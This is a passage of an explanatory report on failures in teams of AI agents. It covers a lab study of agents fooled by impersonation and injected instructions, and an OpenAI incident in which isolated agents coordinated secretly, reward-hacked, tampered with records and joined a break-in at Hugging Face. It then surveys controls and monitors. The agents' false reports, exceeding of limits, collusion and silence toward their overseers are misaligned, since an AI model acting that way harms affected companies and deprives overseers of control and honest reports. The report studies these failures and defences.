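Ash asked for confirmation, but it asked the person who wanted the deletion. Asking Chris instead would have saved the email set-up, and checking the mailbox afterwards would have exposed the false report.

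The report seems to have misled at least one other agent. Ash described the episode on Moltbook, and a day later acquaintances told the researchers that an agent outside the laboratory had put Ash on an "arrests" list. It accused Ash of accessing and deleting Natalie's password without authorisation. In fact, the password was fictional, Natalie had asked for the deletion, and the email still existed. The list has since disappeared, so the evidence is weak. But this is one of the few events in the study that no researcher set up, and it resembles the case in the AI Village where other agents took an empty file as proof that a contact list existed.

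Some of the agents' promises were equally unreliable. In a dispute with a researcher whose name it had published, Ash said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, then replied to the next person who wrote. It had no way to mute the channel, so it could not have kept the promise.

### Agents that warned and restrained one another

The clearest case of one agent restraining another began when Natalie asked both Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Andy later reminded them to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that Natalie was making the same suspicious requests to both of them. Mira asked Andy for guidance and said it would stop complying.

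Doug warned Mira without being told to, but the researchers found no trace of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may have lost it by the next conversation. The same openness to warnings can also spread false ones, and this exchange gave the researchers the idea for the false alarm about Haman Harasha.

Doug and Mira also rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be the real Andy and said an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. They were right, but their reasoning was poor. They checked by asking Andy's Discord account, and an impostor in control of it would also have claimed to be Andy. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support, but here too the agreement added little evidence because both agents relied on the same account.

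Ash refused when a researcher asked it to publish a fake system update containing hidden instructions for other agents. It had decoded the text and recognised an attempt to steal data. Nine days later it sent out the false alarm, probably because that request seemed to come from its owner.

### Whom they serve, what they can undo and who is watching

Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures to three things the agents lacked. The first is a reliable sense of whom they serve. An agent's instructions name its owner, but the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully.

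The agents also lacked a reliable sense of their own limits, including which actions they could not undo. On Mirsky's scale of autonomy, which runs from zero to five, a level-two agent can carry out well-defined subtasks, and a level-three agent can also recognise when to hand over to a person. Shapira and colleagues argue that their agents took actions suited to level four, such as changing their own configuration, with a level-two understanding of what they were doing.

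The agents did not keep track of who could see what they wrote. Ash said it would reply to Natalie "silently via email only", but posted this on a public channel.

The researchers think better engineering can fix some of these failures, but that one problem is more fundamental. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably distinguish its owner's commands from commands in a document. Training a model to rank its instructions by source helps only if the source is labelled correctly.

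The constitution case supports this view, since rewording the request eventually got past every refusal. The other cases suggest that ordinary software could help a lot. Ash could check a user ID and did so when it could see the earlier conversation. It also knew that the email reset was drastic enough to ask about twice. It needed a record that carried over between channels and a rule that sent such questions to Chris.

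### Objections and later tests

Shapira and colleagues designed the study to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example, and not to measure how often agents fail. They did not record every failed attempt, and several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The cases therefore make the agents look easier to fool than they were.

They also can't show which model is safer. Ash appears in eight of the 16 cases, so it had more chances than any other agent both to fail and to refuse. Some of the evidence comes from Doug and Mira's own logs, which they redacted themselves for the website. The study found agents misreporting their work, so someone should compare the redacted logs with the originals.

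Boran (2026), in *AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions*, objects to some press coverage that described the agents as going rogue. The objection is mostly right, though the agents often followed instructions closely, but from the wrong source.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) is the closest thing to a repetition. It describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, running on models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 generation, each represented a person. In one test, an agent received a single message with instructions to disclose private data and pass the request on. The message reached all six agents in the test group and circulated for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls. Unlike Ash and Flux, these agents stopped only when they reached a limit on their actions.

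In another test, an attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against another. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented supporting details. An agent that called the discussion a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes. The invented details are better evidence that agents add to false claims than Ash's mass email is, because Ash was only carrying out what it took to be an order. Microsoft Research also set up fake accounts that vouched for one another, so an agent trying to verify a request ended up asking the attacker. Doug and Mira's check had a similar flaw. A small fraction of the agents adopted security habits that limited how far attacks spread.

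Better models alone may not solve the problem. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injected instructions in a simulated marketplace, but GPT-5 struggled in the network of agents. This suggests that networks are harder to defend, but the two tests used different models, and both models are now more than a year old.

Other researchers have begun to count failures more systematically. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) uses the same 205 attacks on six agents of this kind, which allows a comparison that the laboratory study could not make. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examines problems reported by OpenClaw's users. It draws on more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 security-related reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, from which 162 posts and 180 reports were selected for close study. These contained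 521 instances of software weaknesses. People who have no trouble with their agents seldom write about it, so this doesn't give a failure rate either, but it does show that security problems with such agents also occur outside laboratory tests in which people try to cause them.

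## How 1,200 isolated OpenAI agents came to work together

Ash sent out its false alarm because a person told it to, but in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI began working together without being asked. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and meant to keep the agents apart, but they all used the same software store. Many had impossible tasks, and one left a note in the store asking for help.

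The agents went on to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some also tampered with the records of their own actions.

Two accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own inquiry, which a longer technical report details. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents communicated and what they believed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them, but it let them use its models for free.

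### Notes in a shared store

The store was Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran so that agents without internet access could still install software. It did not separate its users, so agents could see traces of what others had fetched or saved. This made it shared state, although nobody had intended it as a way to communicate.

On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on documents it could not open. While looking for a way around this, it happened to write a file to the store. Four days later, another agent was missing a data file, guessed that some other agent might have it, and left a note asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to write their own.

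OpenAI believes this habit grew out of training in which agents were allowed to share work through a tool made for that purpose. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply.

By July 4, the agents were using the store so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI switched to a rebuilt version on July 6, which erased the messages as a side effect, and resumed its cybersecurity tests the next day. But the agents still shared a store and still had impossible tasks. The main model had also been in training while the old messages were there, so its copies may already have been inclined to look for a way to exchange messages.

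### From one note to 53 agents in three hours

The tests used ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden code. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI nevertheless started tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

On the evening of July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a short request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and within six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The first agent did not realise that it had started the message board and thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It was partly right, because a smaller group had begun using another part of the store about five hours earlier.

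Agents attracting other agents accounted for only part of the board's growth. Just 23 new agents posted in the second three hours, and much of the later growth came after OpenAI started more batches on July 10 and 11. If OpenAI started 20,000 or more agents in total, 1,200 is at most about 6% of them.

Most of the agents that joined were stuck. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so they were nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as the other tasks. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join.

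About 95% of the agents in the break-in ran on one research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sharing a model probably helped the agents understand one another. The first request was so short that an outsider could hardly have understood it, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents often grasped such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar problems.

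### How requests became assignments

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. The new agent read that the founder had already checked one possibility, so it did not check it again. This handoff was better than most of those in the Berkeley catalogue.

The successor decided to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents and appears to have issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

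The successor had useful notes and a large budget, but nobody had appointed it coordinator or given it authority over the other agents. Under the instruction hierarchy, its messages would have had the lowest priority because the agents found them with a tool. Many agents seem to have treated them as instructions anyway. One researcher suggested that training for teamwork might explain this, but testing that explanation was outside the investigators' remit.

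In one exchange, an agent mistook a peer's approval for permission. It hesitated because an action would harm a real company's systems and went beyond its task, but it continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Ash made a similar mistake when it asked Natalie to confirm the email reset.

Still, a shared aim seems to have mattered more than orders in leading agents to join the break-in. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about how OpenAI would score their answers, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not check these labels closely, but the difference is probably too large to be explained by labelling errors.

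### Agents pressed to give up their own tasks

Some of the successor's projects needed agents willing to risk their own tasks. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and tried to persuade them to join experiments that could end their runs.

One agent promised to take part, then asked for a two-hour delay. Another told it to honour its commitment, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent decided to go ahead, though the investigators could not confirm that it did. Another agent agreed to an experiment although it had a very large budget left. After an earlier volunteer announced its experiment and never reported back, the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

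The argument for volunteering can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose an agent has a probability p of passing its own task, and its experiment would raise the probability of passing by d for each of n other agents. If it cares equally about every agent's result, it should volunteer when

n × d > p.

If an experiment would raise 300 agents' chances of passing by a tenth of a percentage point each, then n × d = 0.3. An agent with a 2% chance of passing should volunteer, and one with a 90% chance should not. An agent that thinks its own task is hopeless will therefore agree to almost anything that might help the others.

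But OpenAI had given each agent one task and had not asked it to care about the others' results. An agent that gave up its task for the group was no longer doing what its principal wanted, even if its motive was generous. Such motives seem to have been common, since Wijk and colleagues saw many agents help others at no benefit to themselves and noticed none that used the others' work without contributing.

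### The false belief behind most of the work

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden codes without solving their tasks. Submitting a code would have earned full marks, but the agents wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had obtained it. Because of this, most of their later work was unnecessary even for cheating.

This belief was reasonable because the published ExploitGym paper describes such a check, and OpenAI claimed in its instructions that an agent would fail if it used any other approach. But OpenAI's version of the scoring checked only the code. OpenAI calls the result a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents tried to outwit a grading process they had misunderstood.

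Agents described themselves as "poisoned" once they had seen their code, because they assumed that the scorer would find it in their records and disqualify them. The recruiters used this assumption to argue for sacrifice. No such check existed, so a poisoned agent had everything it needed for full marks, and the agents would have gained nothing by learning how to pass one. In the inequality, p was therefore close to one and d was close to zero.

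The agents could not easily discover their mistake. A run ended when the agent submitted its answer, so no agent could return to report its score. Hundreds of agents agreed about the scoring, but they relied on the same documents.

The belief shaped most of what the agents did. From the evening of July 9 until the break-in began, most activity on the board consisted of attempts to get around the imagined check. The agents joined the break-in mainly because they hoped to find clues about the scoring.

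Telling the agents the truth about the scoring would probably have prevented the break-in, but not the cheating. They could still have submitted their codes and stopped, leaving OpenAI with inflated test results and much less reason to investigate.

The agents also held false beliefs about smaller matters. Their virtual computers sometimes restarted without warning, and one agent inferred a schedule from two large waves of restarts. It persuaded others to speed up their plans before the next wave, but the wave did not come at the time it had predicted.

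### HOLD, VETO and signed messages

The agents developed rules for working with shared files and systems. They used "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a proposal. An "owner" was responsible for a particular piece of work.

Sometimes the rules worked well. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to change the file. The teammate looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. A procedure like this could have helped the agents that fought over the programming language.

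At other times the rules had little effect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. Another found that somebody had changed its work despite a HOLD. Nothing enforced these rules, so a HOLD protected a file only if the other agents read the message and chose to obey it.

New conventions also took time to spread. An agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, but no other agent ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent created one because the main list of messages had become too long. This second mailbox gradually came into use, and other agents copied the idea.

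Agents could post under any name, and on July 13 one accidentally posted as another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Each kept one key secret and published a matching key. Only the secret key could produce that agent's signatures, but anyone could check them with the published key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages.

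Signing messages was a sensible response to impersonation, but a signature only shows that two messages came from the holder of the same key, not that the sender has the right to give orders. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The convention outlasted the agents that started it, as a later group rediscovered the board and copied the practice from the messages there.

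### Some agents objected, but none told a person

Some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as manipulation, and the first agent dropped it.

Such objections rarely changed much, and many agents knew they were going too far. One agent reasoned that the action was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and decided to continue. The agent that vetoed the email had itself found the Hugging Face login details that other agents later used.

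A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. One agent posted an urgent security concern on the board, appealing to other agents, many of which were causing the problem.

### An investigation that relied on AI agents

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million board entries, most of them fragments of files. This was more than they could read, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

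One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, which may have made those agents seem better coordinated or less deceptive than they were. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident too. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it if it had.

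The basic counts are probably more reliable than the stories about particular agents. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the moment each was written. It found 93, so they estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

OpenAI set the period and the questions for the investigation. It could also remove confidential information from the published account, although the investigators say they noted anything important that it removed. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or what the agents did after July 13. They also could not run the main model themselves, so the explanation that teamwork training encouraged the agents to communicate rests on OpenAI's own research.

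### Four patterns and the missed warnings

OpenAI identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour:

- reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication
- adopting goals from other agents

Reward hacking and persistence led a stuck agent to look for a way to cheat. Hundreds of others joined the search because the agents communicated and took on one another's goals. These patterns made one another worse, since an agent that gave up on an impossible task would have had no reason to ask unfamiliar agents for help.

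People at OpenAI had noticed agents using the message board well before July 8. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using it, along with some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. When the store broke down a week later, the leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand its importance.

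The company therefore had information about the board that did not reach the people who needed it. However, passing it on might not have been enough, because the staff on call in June knew about the board and still let the run continue.

OpenAI also had monitoring that might have caught the agents, but was not running it on these tests. The company says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but it may overstate how well the system would have done without hindsight, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on July 20, after a separate alert.

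### What OpenAI had changed by November

OpenAI stopped the tests, shut down the main model and removed Artifactory from the environment where its agents ran. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold in mid-August. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the company removed other potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing permissions.

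OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, one layer checks the model's activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At their pace during the first three hours, the agents would have posted about 200 messages in 30 minutes.

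Some of the training changes address the causes more directly. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent with the founder's impossible task would then have an acceptable alternative to asking other agents for help. In August, OpenAI was also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions.

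In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline training and testing, and using OpenAI's strongest models to attack the company's own defences. It also lists communication between isolated tasks among its findings, so separating agents evidently takes more than removing one shared store.

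On November 9, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which the company's *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about that document, reports that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

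### Failed coordination or unauthorised coordination?

The project largely failed by the agents' own standards. By July 13, they had not found a general way to fool the scorer, which would have accepted their codes anyway. They had overwritten one another's work, acted on bad forecasts and ended some of their own runs for very little benefit. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

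The agents also did well at much of what other teams in this report did badly. They shared facts without being asked, passed on useful notes, divided the work and improved their rules when something went wrong. The investigators think the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, though this is a judgement rather than an experimental result. Single agents had already tried to get around their restrictions in May, so the board did not create the problem, but it probably made it much larger.

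The incident is best described as unauthorised coordination that contained many smaller coordination failures. It is closer to what Hammond and colleagues call collusion than to miscoordination. More reliable HOLD messages and fewer wasted experiments would therefore probably have made the break-in worse.

Letting the agents talk to one another was not necessarily a mistake. Doug used a shared channel to warn Mira about suspicious requests, and an agent on the OpenAI board could have used the board to tell the others to stop and alert a person. But no one on the board had the authority to decide what the agents should be doing, and the agents gave that role to one another.

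## Controls on agent teams and the evidence for them

The agents on OpenAI's message board had rules about who could change what, but nothing enforced them. Most controls on agent teams are similar rules enforced by software or people outside the agents. Several have done well in tests, mostly against errors and attacks that researchers planted.

### Testing a team before it goes live

Reid and colleagues wrote their 2025 report for organisations that control all of their own agents. They describe six ways in which teams of these agents fail, each with a hypothetical example.

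| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and other agents buy materials and book trucks to match |
| Communication failure | A grid agent's "stable" becomes "repaired" in a public announcement |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same scam |
| Conformity bias | A planning panel follows its first speaker's enthusiasm for social media and forgets trade shows |
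| Deficient theory of mind | One agent orders games consoles to meet a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250%, which ends the surge |
| Mixed motives | One agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so another splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 |

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can look identical in a log, because both end with every agent giving the same wrong answer. A tester can tell them apart by first questioning each agent separately. If the agents already agree on the wrong answer, changing how they talk to one another won't help much, and the team probably needs a different model or an outside source of facts.

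Reid and colleagues recommend testing agent teams in stages that gradually expose the organisation to more harm. Testers start with simple simulations, then move to a sandbox, an isolated environment with realistic constraints. Next comes a small pilot in real conditions with extra supervision. Monitoring continues once the team is in full use. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous one, someone should find out why before the team moves to the next stage.

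Simulations leave out much of what happens in real use, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If a team of agents mishandles 2% of simulated requests and the factor is three, the company deploying it should plan for it to mishandle 6% of real ones. They advise a larger factor for more complex settings, but the exact size is a matter of judgement.

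Planting faults is a faster way to find rare failures than repeating a simulation. A team that fails in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In pilots, the extra supervision can hide coordination problems. If a person approves every payment during the pilot, nobody learns what the payment agent would have done with a bad request without that approval.

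Test results also go out of date. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented testing practices, point out that an agent with lasting memory changes from one week to the next, even if nobody announces it. They suggest setting conditions under which the evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

### A refund request passing through four agents

Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that a coffee machine arrived broken. The customer asks for a $900 refund and says a supervisor has approved it, but the machine cost $400 and nobody has approved a refund. An intake agent summarises the email, an order agent looks up the purchase, a decision agent applies the refund policy and a payment agent sends the money.

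| Where it acts | Control | Effect on this request |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request arrives | Owner and conflict rule | Only the decision agent may change the status of a refund, and the head of customer service settles disputes |
| Intake agent | Limited permissions | The agent can read email but can't make payments |
| Each handoff | Provenance | "$900" and "approved" reach the other agents as the customer's claims |
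| After the decision agent | Independent check | Software compares the refund with the order and rejects $900 |
| Payment agent | Limits | The agent can pay each order back once and has three attempts |
| All four agents | Monitoring | A program compares the whole run with normal runs |
| Before the payment | Escalation | A person approves large or disputed refunds and can freeze all payments |

The controls overlap, so one can catch an error when another fails. If the intake agent drops the words "the customer says", the comparison with the order still catches the wrong amount. But several of them rely on the same order record. If the shop had entered the price as $900, the provenance filter, the independent check and perhaps the human reviewer would all accept that amount.

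### Owners and rules for conflicts

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. An owner can settle this conflict in advance, but only if somebody foresaw it. For conflicts nobody foresaw, a company can decide beforehand how the agents should resolve them.

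Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, compared three such methods on a simulated power grid. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared diesel generators and batteries. One aimed to save money by running the generators and discharging the batteries while grid power was expensive. The other aimed to keep reserves by leaving the generators off and charging the batteries. The agents negotiated directly, went through a mediator agent, or submitted proposals to a fixed procedure.

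The procedure calculates a weighted average of the proposals in each round and asks the agents to respond to it. After the first round, an agent's weight is

w = (distance of its first proposal from the last average) / (distance of its current proposal from the last average).

An agent that has halved its distance from the average gets a weight of 2, while one that has not moved gets a weight of 1. Moving toward the average therefore gives an agent more influence over the next average.

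Over 20 trials, the three methods produced similar results, with little diesel use and modest battery discharge. Poudel and colleagues consider this better for both agents than a compromise midway between their positions. The cost agent gave up diesel because the batteries mattered more to its goal.

In the trials described in detail, direct negotiation reached agreement in five rounds and mediation in nine. The fixed procedure had not produced agreement after ten rounds, because one agent still proposed charging the batteries and the other proposed discharging them. The system then used the last weighted average as its default. Having a default is probably the part of the design that would transfer best to other systems, since decisions about a power grid can't be delayed indefinitely until two agents agree.

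This is a small test, with two copies of one model disputing a single simulated hour. The averaging procedure also needs numbers, so it can't settle a choice such as Rust or Go. Even where the agents can compromise, they may trade away something their principals care about, so an owner should set the range of acceptable results first.

When agents share a goal and merely get in one another's way, a lock is enough. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simultaneous access led to corruption rates of 0.46% when two workers used a directory and 98.46% when ten wrote to the same data. With protection, the rate was zero in every scenario. The author works for a company and is promoting their own remedy, so the figures call for caution, but a working lock should reduce the rate to zero.

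### Limited permissions and separation

Permissions limit how far a mistake or an attack can spread. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote together, includes a scenario much like the refund team. A customer support agent uses another company's scheduling component, which an attacker takes over. The system checks permissions only at start-up, so the agent can still call sensitive account functions. The agent is also not isolated from neighbouring agents, so the attacker soon reaches the ones that handle billing and refunds.

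Checking permissions on every request would have closed the first gap, and separating the agents would have closed the second. In the refund team, the payment system could require an approved case number for each payment, no matter which agent requests it.

The software also has to check the permissions of the person behind a request, as well as the agent's. The agencies describe an update agent that can write to any file on a company's devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both, although the insider has no right to delete logs. Security specialists call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy. A check on the agent's own permissions would not catch this, because the agent was allowed to delete the files.

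These scenarios are hypothetical, but real cases also suggest that permissions matter. Root access let the three agents with incompatible instructions sabotage one another, and a store that did not separate its users let OpenAI's agents communicate. This evidence does not show how many failures tighter permissions would prevent.

Dividing permissions among agents creates more handoffs, and each handoff can lose information. Agents may also find ways around a limit. The agent that split its purchases got around the cap on single orders, but a cap on the total value of orders per week would have stopped it. No permission system prevents a mistake within an agent's permissions, such as paying $400 to a customer whose machine works.

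### Tracking where each claim came from

Xie and colleagues tested a filter that tracks the claims in messages between agents. Without the filter, a planted false claim usually reached the final result if it came with a phrase such as "per company policy".

The filter intercepts each message before delivery, and GPT-4o mini splits it into individual claims. A small language model then compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. A claim that follows from the record passes. If a claim contradicts the record, the filter blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. Any other claim counts as uncertain.

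The filter's setting determines how it handles uncertain claims. The Speed setting forwards them with a warning label. The Balanced setting checks those from influential agents, such as coordinators and summarisers, against a knowledge base. The Strict setting checks them all. An agent can retry only a limited number of times, so a dispute over one claim cannot block the team forever. After the last retry, the filter removes any claims it still classifies as false and forwards unresolved ones with a label.

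In the refund example, "$900" contradicts the order record, so the filter would send it back. "A supervisor approved this" matches nothing in the record. On the Speed setting, that claim would reach the decision agent labelled as unverified, and the agent could still wrongly act on it.

Xie and colleagues compared the filter with three alternatives. The first had agents review their own messages, the second, AGrail, judged whole messages, and the third, a control-flow guard, limited which agents each agent could pass work to. The table gives averages over three frameworks and three kinds of false claim.

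| Method | Final result free of the false claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

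AGrail and the control-flow guard often kept the false claim out by stopping the team from producing anything usable. The filter can remove one false sentence and keep the rest of the message, so the work usually continues.

Some types of false claims got through more often than average. In LangGraph, the Speed setting blocked only 58% of false claims that cited company policy. Even the Strict setting blocked only 77% of false claims presented as urgent security fixes.

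The filter also increases token use. In a separate test, unprotected runs averaged about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds. Compared with those runs, the Speed setting uses nearly three times as many tokens and the Strict setting nearly eight times as many. Speed is probably the better choice for most teams, because Strict adds only five percentage points of protection.

Most of the filter's benefit depends on blocking false claims. When Xie and colleagues let the filter detect false claims but not block them, only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no filter. The detection-only runs still used about 35,000 tokens. A company that buys a detection tool but doesn't act on its alerts could see similarly little benefit.

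The paper's main results include no direct false-alarm rate, but they give some idea of the damage from false alarms. A filter that wrongly blocked many true claims would often make the final result unusable, yet in each setting only one or two runs in a hundred ended free of the false claim but unusable. That figure excludes false alarms that only made an agent rewrite a message, which would still require extra computation.

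The filter can't catch an omission, because a missing fact leaves no claim to check. It could also make hidden-profile problems worse by putting a warning label on true facts that only one agent knows. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, so a company with patchy records should expect worse results.

### Checks before a result is accepted

Self-review did especially badly when a false claim cited company policy, keeping the claim out of the final result in only 0.8% to 5.8% of runs, depending on the framework. When an agent that has accepted a false premise reviews its own work, it will usually find that the work follows from the premise.

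Having an agent repeat its work is more effective but produces many false alarms. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat a question-answering task three more times and flagged the original answer if it differed from the majority. This caught 83% of hallucinations, or invented facts, but also flagged 46% of normal runs. Five repetitions took nearly twice as long but caught only 84% of hallucinations and flagged 47% of normal runs. Repetition also can't catch an error that the agent makes every time.

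A second model can judge the work instead. Solomon and colleagues gave each agent's input and output to GPT-4o, which caught only 21% of the hallucinations. It caught 97% of the attacks hidden in web pages, but it also flagged 87% of the normal runs in that test. People will learn to ignore a judge that flags nearly everything, which makes it little better than having no judge.

These judges are old, and a newer model would probably do better. The refund team can avoid the problem for much of its work by using ordinary software to check that a refund doesn't exceed the price and hasn't already been paid. These checks cost almost nothing to run and give the same answer every time. They can't determine whether a photograph shows a broken coffee machine, so that still needs a model or a person. A central coordinator that reads its workers' results also adds some protection, but it may miss the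 same errors they do.

### Limits on spending, retries and delegation

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overspent in real use. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 software projects for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Each incident includes a quotation from a user or developer, and some include a reported loss. The largest reported loss is about $2,150, from a single user.

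The catalogue doesn't show how common overspending is, because Khan chose projects partly for having such problems. In a separate check of 20 popular projects selected without cost-related keywords, 12 had at least one relevant report. One person labelled these reports, often from little more than the title and first comment.

Khan's main collection has 110 entries, which include the 63 incidents, gaps that developers acknowledged, requests for missing budget features and a few borderline cases. Two raters agreed well on whether an entry described a bug, a feature request or something else (kappa 0.84), but much less on what had caused the problem (kappa 0.44), so the numbers for each cause are rough. Retry loops account for 27 entries and poor visibility of costs for 22. Only 11 involve an agent delegating work to several others, so most overspending seems possible with a single agent.

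Delegation can itself cause agents to overspend a shared budget. Suppose two agents share a budget with $1 left, and each is about to make a call that costs 80 cents. If both check the balance before either has paid, both calls go ahead and the agents spend $1.60. Khan reproduced this kind of error with a shared counter that had no lock, and the agents exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. With a proper lock, they stayed within the limit in all 30.

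Khan also built a budget tool in the programming language Rust, so that a program in which two agents could spend the same money will not compile. It was as successful as the locked counter and, unlike the counter, doesn't rely on a programmer remembering the lock. But it only helps teams whose software is written in Rust, and none of the 21 projects is.

To stay within a spending limit, the software must reserve money for each call before it knows the price. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. A 10-cent call may therefore need 50 cents in the budget, which could stop an agent that had enough money to continue. Asking the provider for an exact token count nearly eliminates the excess but adds about one to two seconds per call. The spending guarantee also fails for reasoning models, which many current agents rely on, because providers charge for hidden reasoning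 that the usual limit on output length does not cover.

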